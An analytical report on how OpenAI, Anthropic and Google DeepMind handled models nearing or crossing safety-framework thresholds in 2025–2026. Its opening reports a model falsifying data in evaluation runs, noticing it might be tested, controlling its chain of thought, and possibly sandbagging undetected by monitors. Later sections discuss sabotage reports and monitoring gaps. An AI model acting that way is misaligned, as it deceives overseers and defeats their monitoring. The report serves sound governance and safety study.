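Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in 41% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo had three days to test the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

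The last row of the table shows the most serious weakness in the case for release. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra is much better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra trying to underperform secretly. This weakens both the monitoring and the capability tests, since a model that can hide an ability could appear to be below a threshold. However, OpenAI had to instruct Astra to hide its underperformance when testing for this, and found no sign that it could conceal complex reasoning. Monitors that also saw the model's actions caught every attack on the forbidden target.

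OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use also has gaps. For some requests from outside software, it can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. The monitors run alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before they intervene. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and regards the model's own alignment as the main protection. The behavioural tests are therefore very important, but their results are mixed.

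OpenAI presents reasonable evidence that Astra is harder to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol and usually better behaved. It is harder to judge whether this "sufficiently" minimises the risk of severe harm, because Astra is also better at carrying out attacks and OpenAI did not publish a maximum acceptable level of risk. The public report is a summary, and the internal version includes details that could help attackers. Outsiders can check many of the results but not the standard OpenAI used to weigh them.

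### How much of the response came from the framework

The Astra case can be read as a success for OpenAI's framework. The company had described a dangerous ability more than a year earlier, tested for it, and delayed a valuable product when it could not rule the ability out. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. Staff also had a threshold to cite when asking for a delay, which is useful in a company under pressure to release quickly.

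The Critical rating is good evidence for this reading, because OpenAI could have cited results from Irregular, an outside security company, to argue for a High rating instead. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks without expert guidance. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven in the top tier.

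The argument against the framework is that it required OpenAI to be careful without specifying what to do. OpenAI had not published the update it expected to make before any model became Critical, so staff designed the safeguards while a finished or nearly finished model was waiting for release. Every week of delay was expensive by then, which made it a bad time to decide how much protection was enough.

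OpenAI would also have taken some of these precautions without the framework. The Hugging Face breach had already led it to stop risky research runs and start rebuilding its test environments. After the finding on Astra, OpenAI also put stricter controls on that model, widened its monitoring and delayed the model's release. These important steps were easier to take because much of the security work had already begun. If Astra had crossed the threshold without a recent breach, OpenAI would have had more work to do, and the framework would have given it little guidance on where to start.

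The framework worked well as a warning, since the threshold prompted OpenAI to act before anyone had used Astra to cause serious harm, which is the threshold's most important purpose. But it was a poor standard for the response, whose quality depended on the judgment of the people in charge that August. Other leaders could have resumed work after a week, with weaker controls, and claimed to have specified a Critical standard.

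### Where the promised rewrite stands

In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework but did not commit to a publication date. The new version had not appeared among its safety posts by 9 November. Axios reported that the company was rewriting the framework, which mostly dated back to 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI plans to cover safeguards across both training and deployment, reflect the abilities of future models, and involve outside organisations as the approach develops.

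OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for large training runs were also unfinished when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Such safety cases would help with decisions like the restart on 28 August, because staff would have to explain why a run was safe before it began, and colleagues could challenge the argument while the plan was still easy to change. The guidelines' value will depend on whether an inadequate safety case can stop a run, and on who decides that it is inadequate.

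OpenAI could use the rewrite to settle several questions that the two disputed cases raised. It could state whether safeguards against misalignment depend on long-range autonomy, and which kinds of training count as "further development". It could also make its conduct in August a rule by requiring a pause whenever it cannot rule out Critical capability. Most urgently, it could specify Critical safeguards for biology and self-improvement before a model needs them.

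OpenAI has started this work in biology, where it rates Astra as High. OpenAI says its staff are developing four scenarios for threats at the Critical level, and that a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts helped expand the list of safeguards it is considering. Astra did not reach any of the company's four current warning scores for Critical biological capability. If OpenAI publishes a standard before any of its models reaches one of those scores, it will avoid writing one under the pressure it faced with Astra.

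## How Anthropic and Google DeepMind acted when models neared or crossed thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards already active, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In November 2026 it declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. By the end of that month it had paused the general release of new advanced models, though training probably continued. Google DeepMind's models passed alert thresholds in 2025, and in one case the public learned of this more than a month after the model's release.

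### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

The threshold at issue for Claude Opus 4 was the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model had more knowledge of such weapons than its predecessors, and Anthropic decided that it could no longer clearly rule the ability out, though it had not concluded that the model could provide such help. Anthropic's policy at the time therefore required it to treat the model as over the threshold.

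On release day, 22 May, Anthropic announced that both parts of the ASL-3 Standard were in force. Classifiers screened questions and answers in real time and blocked help with a narrow set of weapons topics. Anthropic also monitored use of the model and paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. To protect the weights, it required two people to approve access and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are a very large file, so a thief who can copy only a little at a time may be noticed before finishing. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

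Anthropic presented the full safeguards as complete when it released Opus 4, so it did not need the interim clause. It had narrowed the security standard eight days before the launch.

The period before release day is less clear. A developer holds a new model's weights for weeks while testing it. If Anthropic began to doubt that Opus 4 was below the threshold before finishing the security work, its promise to reduce interim risk would have applied to the stored weights, and it would have needed a stopgap such as an isolated network.

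The decision was up to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2, they also had to inform the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the US government.

The ruling-out standard worked well here because Anthropic staff had been building the safeguards since at least October 2024. When the test results were unclear, the company could turn on the safeguards instead of arguing about the results.

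### Eleven months without classifiers for contractors

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). That is about 400,000 exchanges a day. Opus 4 launched less than fifteen months before the report, so the classifiers were probably off for these contractors for most of the time that Anthropic had been promising these protections.

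The danger was smaller than it seems from the number alone. A company knows who its contractors are, and most of the exchanges were presumably about ordinary subjects. Anthropic's old policy also allowed different safeguards for trusted users. But Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap, as the security blog ai.rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so it had not weighed the risk and chosen this arrangement.

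No interim rule would have helped, because these rules apply only once the developer realises that a safeguard is missing. A developer could reduce this risk by automatically checking that the classifiers are running on every route to the model, including those that only staff and contractors use.

Anthropic changed its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding the gap, though ai.rud.is notes that the new rating was still no higher than "low". The disclosure is also evidence for regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic introduced when it dropped the interim clause. The blogger Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

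### Google DeepMind's alerts in 2025

Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model, without a safety report. The detailed safety results it published more than a month later showed that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyber attacks but had not reached the critical capability level. Google DeepMind responded with a plan that included more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

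The alert prompted work on safeguards before a model reached the critical level, which was its main purpose. The framework required a safety case only at that level, so it did not forbid the release. But outsiders could not examine the finding until people had been using the model for weeks. Google explained the delay by saying it had considered the March release experimental. This is a weak reason, because the label did not change what users could do with the model.

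In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer before it answers. Google DeepMind reported, this time with the release, that the model had enough technical knowledge in some areas to pass the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also described added protections against misuse. As Anthropic had with Opus 4, Google DeepMind added protections while still unsure how dangerous the model was, but only Anthropic's policy required this.

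Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, also passed the cyber alert threshold, but Google DeepMind reported that the model had not reached any critical capability level. Several generations of models can therefore fall between the two thresholds. That gives staff time to prepare, but it also makes it easier to treat an alert as routine.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the sabotage report

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two research thresholds, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It already had the ASL-3 security that this threshold required, so the only safeguard it lacked was the written argument about misalignment.

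On 10 February Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable.

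Anthropic had already practised writing a sabotage risk report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models on sale in the summer of 2025 and concluded that the risk of harmful independent action by them contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

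In effect, Anthropic supplied much of what the threshold would have required without conceding that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. This is a good way to act early when the missing safeguard is a document, but it would be far more burdensome for a new security system, which may take months to build and slow down everyone who works with the model.

A voluntary report is also a weaker check than a required one. If Anthropic had decided that it could not rule out the threshold, the old policy would have required an adequate argument before deployment. Because the report was voluntary, Anthropic could publish it a few days after the launch, and a weak argument would not have kept the model off the market. Anthropic's doubts did not lead it to place any special restrictions on the model.

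METR (2026), an outside reviewer, received an unredacted copy of the sabotage report and examined the argument in both the February version and a revised version from March. To judge Opus 4.6's abilities, METR also used its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. The review raises doubts about how well Anthropic could rule out dangerous research abilities at the time. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It eventually agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release,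 including its own tests.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up in AI research before full automation. Six months later, Anthropic declared its threshold met on that basis.

### The August 2026 Risk Report and METR's October review

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. The most capable, an unreleased model referred to as Model 2, slightly surpassed Claude Mythos 5 overall. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with "noticeably less conviction", according to ai.rud.is, because the models had become too capable for Anthropic's best tests.

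Anthropic's case on misalignment rests on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore depends heavily on the models not being badly misaligned.

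METR's best guess was also that the risk was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But its reviewers thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training than Anthropic did. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

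If limited capabilities keep the risk low, each more capable model removes some of that protection, and safeguards have to improve at the same rate to prevent a gap. But a more capable model may be just as safe as the last one if good alignment keeps the risk low.

Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed Anthropic's report, saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but the reviewers report that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The outside review found a serious weakness, but it came two months after the report appeared, and the reviewers had no power to require a change.

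### Was AI research moving twice as fast?

The research threshold is easier to quantify, because one way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed a speed-up of less than two times. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the private version of the report, used its figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times.

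METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Nobody can measure the pace of progress well enough to tell a 1.97-fold speed-up from a twofold one. If the normal pace is ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, a 1.97-fold speed-up would bring a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. In a longer study published the same day, based on eleven weeks of work and interviews with about fifteen employees, METR put the current speed-up at roughly two. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending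 on how METR analysed the benchmarks. In the example, that range corresponds to yearly gains of between 11-fold and 585-fold.

The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and the causes add up, progress without AI would now be 1.2 times its old rate, so AI has made progress only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before it was double what it would be without AI. This difference could matter because Version 3.4 compares the pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. But the policy also refers to automation accounting for a substantial part of the doubling, which is an easier test to meet.

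Readers can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could itself be dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on the study and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

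A ruling-out standard would have required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed in August, 88 days before it declared the crossing. With a calculated factor of 1.97 and so much uncertainty, Anthropic could hardly have shown then that it was well below the threshold.

### How Anthropic declared the threshold met

Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in documents for its stock market listing. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

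| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic reports a speed-up of less than a factor of two |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it may soon meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic writes in a safety report that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet it, but that this is uncertain |
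| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |
| 18 November | Public figures condemn Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI |
| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive announces a pause in general releases |

The statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent because they are about different things. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 by itself did not meet the threshold and was not close to replacing its research staff. It based its wider determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because Anthropic can meet the threshold if it should "observe or expect" a doubling.

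Zinner defends the use of expectations because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it, so waiting for proof would mean acting late. This is a strong argument, and a cautious company should declare a threshold met before the evidence is complete. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast because, as Zinner notes, the company did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

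Anthropic's policy might have allowed it to announce the finding much later. The next Risk Report was not due until mid-February 2027, about three months after the filing. The 30-day rule for dangerous internal models might not have applied, because it covers models already in use. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages as of 12 November. Companies that mislead investors can face lawsuits, so the listing probably gave Anthropic a stronger reason to disclose the finding promptly than its safety policy did.

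Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make such decisions. The directors presumably knew, because US law requires a majority of them to sign the registration for a public offering.

The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The report came the day before the company's stock market listing. "Activated" most likely refers to Anthropic's plans for the research threshold.

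The listing also made the declaration easy to attack. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, condemned Anthropic in a statement for racing towards AI that can build itself. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, claimed that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement is their competitive advantage. Faster research is indeed both a danger and a selling point. That is a reason for someone who does not benefit from Anthropic's share price to check the evidence, though it doesn't make the declaration false.

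### What the policy required in November

Reaching the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Under version 3.4, Anthropic planned systematic alignment tests in addition to the security projects and activity logs described earlier. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Missing a goal would, in Anthropic's words, "reflect poorly" on the company, but would not require it to pause.

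Some of this work was ready. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April. One roadmap goal was to develop an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. But the goal concerned classifiers meant to guard against chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it does little about the main danger at the research threshold, that AI systems inside the company change faster than people can supervise them.

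Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may lose visibility" into some of its own processes. Planned activity logs are meant to address this.

Two firmer duties might also have applied. The duty to delay development applies only if there is clear evidence that the company leads its competitors, which would be hard to find two months after OpenAI released Astra. The duty to get an outside review applies only if a model is found to have crossed the threshold. The November determination rested on future models, so the company could argue that no existing model had triggered this duty. It did promise further reports, and was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding.

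Anthropic's policy before February 2026 would have been stricter on paper. Anthropic had at least promised to specify stronger safeguards before training a model that reached its higher research threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* somewhat overstates the old rule, describing it as a binary trigger under which Anthropic would stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

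### The pause in releases

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause did not rule out giving a model to selected users or Anthropic's own staff.

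Training probably continued. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does want development to slow down, and describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards voluntarily following his proposed legislation.

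Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required the pause, which probably cost the company sales. This counts against the view that a company will do only what its framework requires. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and competitors, customers and staff have no agreed standard for judging whether the safeguards are ready.

Pausing releases is also a poor response to the threshold Anthropic had just met. If staff keep using the unreleased model, research could continue to accelerate while the public sees less of it.

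Amodei proposes a rule that would address this by making a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Staff could use that time to test the model and finish its safeguards before relying on it for research. The wait would cover most of the 100-day gap in the running example. But Amodei presents the rule as part of an outline for legislation, and version 3.4 does not include it.

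| Case | Threshold | Safeguards in place | What the company restricted | Who decided | Who heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Passed the cyber alert threshold | A response plan, with work on safeguards under way | The release went ahead | Google DeepMind's internal bodies | The public, more than a month after release |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the weapons threshold | The full ASL-3 Standard, as Anthropic then defined it | Help with a narrow set of weapons topics | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The public on release day; the policy also required notice to the board, the trust and the US government |
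| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Passed the weapons alert threshold | Added protections against misuse | Release to subscribers went ahead | Google DeepMind's internal bodies | The public, at release |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Judged below the lower research threshold | ASL-3 safeguards and a voluntary sabotage report | Nothing because of the doubts about this threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The public and METR |
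| Anthropic's overall progress, November 2026 | Met the threshold for automated research, based on expectations | ASL-3 protections, improved jailbreak testing and unfinished security projects | General release of new advanced models, by 30 November | The same two executives, under the policy | Investors on 10 November, through a public filing |

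## Closing the gap by changing the requirement

A safeguard gap ends when the developer finishes the required safeguards or stops requiring them. Suppose that on 10 April, while the developer in the running example is still building its classifiers, a rival releases an equally capable model with no protection against misuse. Some of the developer's staff argue that waiting until 20 June no longer protects anyone. The developer could invoke a clause about competitors, redefine the safeguard so that the pathogen filter is enough, or raise the threshold so that the March model falls below it. Anthropic has amended its policy to narrow a security standard, reword its thresholds and turn many of its stricter safeguards into recommendations.

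### Clauses about competitors

METR foresaw this problem when it proposed such policies in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the proposal and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, quotes it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the proposal, a developer could continue if its rivals posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including campaigning hard for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

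Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception. According to GovAI, the policy mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own models would add little to the danger. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic could lower its safeguards before it began campaigning, whereas METR had made campaigning a precondition.

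OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it adjust the safeguards it requires in a risk area. Four conditions apply:

- It must rigorously confirm that another company has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to validate this claim.

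OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were, because Anthropic could act on a forecast about a rival and did not promise to stay more careful than that rival. But if the rival has no safeguards at all, even the pathogen filter would meet OpenAI's condition to stay more protective. The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. Fortune reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published the framework in April 2025.

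OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. A rival's careless release raises that baseline, so weaker safeguards might look sufficient. OpenAI would then have made its requirement easier to meet without changing it, and could argue that it had no adjustment to acknowledge.

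Google DeepMind's ordinary tests also depend on what other developers do. It may accept security that matches what others use for similar models, and it may count the protections on other public models in a safety case. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, notes that Google DeepMind expects the full benefit of its security measures only if the industry adopts them broadly. This holds to the extent that a thief who fails at one company can try another.

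### The marginal-risk argument

The reasoning behind these clauses has five steps:

1. What matters to the public is the total risk from all AI models, whoever makes them.
2. If a rival offers the same dangerous ability without safeguards, attackers can use the rival's model.
3. The developer's own safeguards therefore prevent little harm.
4. Those safeguards cost money, customers and time, some of which the developer could spend on safety research.
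5. The developer may therefore do more good by lowering them.

Attackers can switch to a rival's model only if it is as capable and as easy to obtain as OpenAI's. OpenAI's clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released. Attackers can't use such a model unless they steal it, so OpenAI should usually find that weakening its own safeguards would increase the overall risk.

The argument can also go wrong when every developer calculates correctly. Suppose three companies have equally capable models. The table gives invented yearly chances of a disaster for each number of companies without safeguards. Attackers need only one unprotected model, so the first company without safeguards adds most of the misuse risk. For sabotage, each unprotected company has an independent 4% chance of a model causing a disaster.

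| Companies without safeguards | Risk from misuse | Risk from sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 12% | 11.5% |

When none of the three companies has safeguards against misuse, each can truthfully report that adding its own would reduce the risk only from 12% to 11%. These reductions add up to 3 percentage points, but together the companies have raised the risk by 11 points, so their calculations of marginal risk leave out the other 8.

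The order in which companies drop their safeguards also matters. The first company to drop them raises the misuse risk by 8 percentage points, so it can't claim that its contribution is small. The second adds 2 points and the third adds 1, so each company that drops its safeguards makes it easier for the next to justify doing the same. Anthropic defines marginal-risk analysis as accounting for risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. In this example, the risk is unavoidable only if each company treats the others' decisions as fixed. A law or agreement covering all three could bring the risk back down to 1%.

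The argument is much weaker for sabotage. If two companies already run unprotected systems, a third adds 3.7 points, nearly as much as the 4 points it would add alone. A rival's dangerous model doesn't make a developer's own model less likely to cause harm. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent it from lowering safeguards in this case, but the clause doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of risk.

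Anthropic's current policy partly addresses the problem through disclosure. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if Anthropic's own contribution is limited. If Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. If all three companies in the example published such reports, readers would at least learn about the 12%.

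### Amending the standard

A company can amend its own standard even if no rival has been careless. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that the security part of that standard had to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

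Anthropic counted employees as sophisticated insiders if they had lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. The standard still had to stop a salesperson without such access from copying the weights, but it did not have to stop an engineer who could already reach them, even if the engineer used simple methods.

For weapons, Anthropic argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that works across many kinds of request, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also judged that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but it can fix a jailbreak. If a single employee posted the weights online, everyone would have access to an unguarded model that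 Anthropic couldn't recall.

The timing suggests that Anthropic may have changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. Karnofsky recalls that some people thought ASL-3 security had to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights. He considers that unrealistic in the time available. If the earlier text required it, Anthropic might have had a security gap on 22 May and needed an interim measure or a later release. But Karnofsky also thinks Anthropic probably meets the lower standard in the amended text even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which would mean the company built more than that standard required.

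Anthropic needed its board's approval for this change and had to publish the new text before it took effect. It did not have to use its competitor footnote, acknowledge any extra risk, or campaign for regulation.

Amendments can also remove a whole area of risk. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework, so no model can now reach a threshold for it. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not explain these removals. That September, OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, one of the areas Anthropic had dropped.

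### Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite

Before the rewrite, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. GovAI observes that Anthropic now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

Version 3.0 set out three scenarios involving competitors. Two of them, described earlier, can require Anthropic to delay a model at the automated-research threshold. In the third, a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay development or release. If Anthropic has no clear lead and even one relevant competitor is careless, none of the scenarios requires it to wait.

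Anthropic's main justification is that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Anthropic calls this a collective-action problem, meaning that each company's best choice depends on what the others do. This goes further than the marginal-risk argument because it implies that one company's strict safeguards could make the world less safe.

Anthropic also said in its announcement that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic therefore had little strong evidence to show governments,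 which were already more interested in competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its higher standards alone. It cited RAND's finding that the highest security level, level 5, is "currently not possible". This supports only part of Anthropic's case, because GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard with level 4, although Anthropic had expected that its higher research threshold might need more than ASL-4. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher standards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

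Karnofsky puts more weight on how the old policy affected Anthropic's judgment. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

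Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, when doing so no longer automatically required a pause. This fits the account above, but the stock market listing gave the company another reason to disclose the finding, so the case does not clearly show whether the new policy made it more candid.

Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed the competitor exception. Karnofsky concedes that this would not obviously have been wrong, but gives three reasons against it. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one based on achievable goals and the other on whatever would make the risk very low. The evidence of danger would probably have been too ambiguous to alarm the public when Anthropic invoked the exception. And other developers might have concluded that they could scrap their commitments once they became inconvenient. The last reason also applies to rewriting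 the policy, although Anthropic explained its reasons before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its rule.

### How outsiders judged the rewrite

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the assessment for GovAI, were at first rather negative but became more positive as they studied the new policy. They argue that Anthropic had three options:

- Keep its promise and pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind.
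- Keep the promise but use the exception, which would reward Anthropic for understating its marginal risk.
- Drop the promise and explain why.

They prefer the last because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment the company won't follow. They also welcome the greater transparency of the Risk Reports, especially about internal models, and of the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

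They are mainly concerned that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and they expect a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies the release to draw less attention. They worry less about this than some other critics do, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on what rivals do. It could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. This is a strong objection, because the collective-action argument does not justify leaving out measures that would barely slow the company down. They add that if the argument is right, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.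 Its chief executive partly did so in November 2026 by outlining legislation.

They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind's next update, two months later, instead recommended stronger security for its misuse thresholds. OpenAI's planned rewrite will be a better test of this fear, because OpenAI announced it after its models had begun to approach Critical thresholds.

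The harshest criticism is that Anthropic broke its word. A commenter on Karnofsky's post writes that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and calls the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". The commenter accepts that the text always allowed revision, but says employees dismissed people who predicted one. Karnofsky agrees that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

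The policy itself contributed to this impression. Version 2.2 promised on its first page not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but put the exception for cases where rivals were careless in footnote 17.

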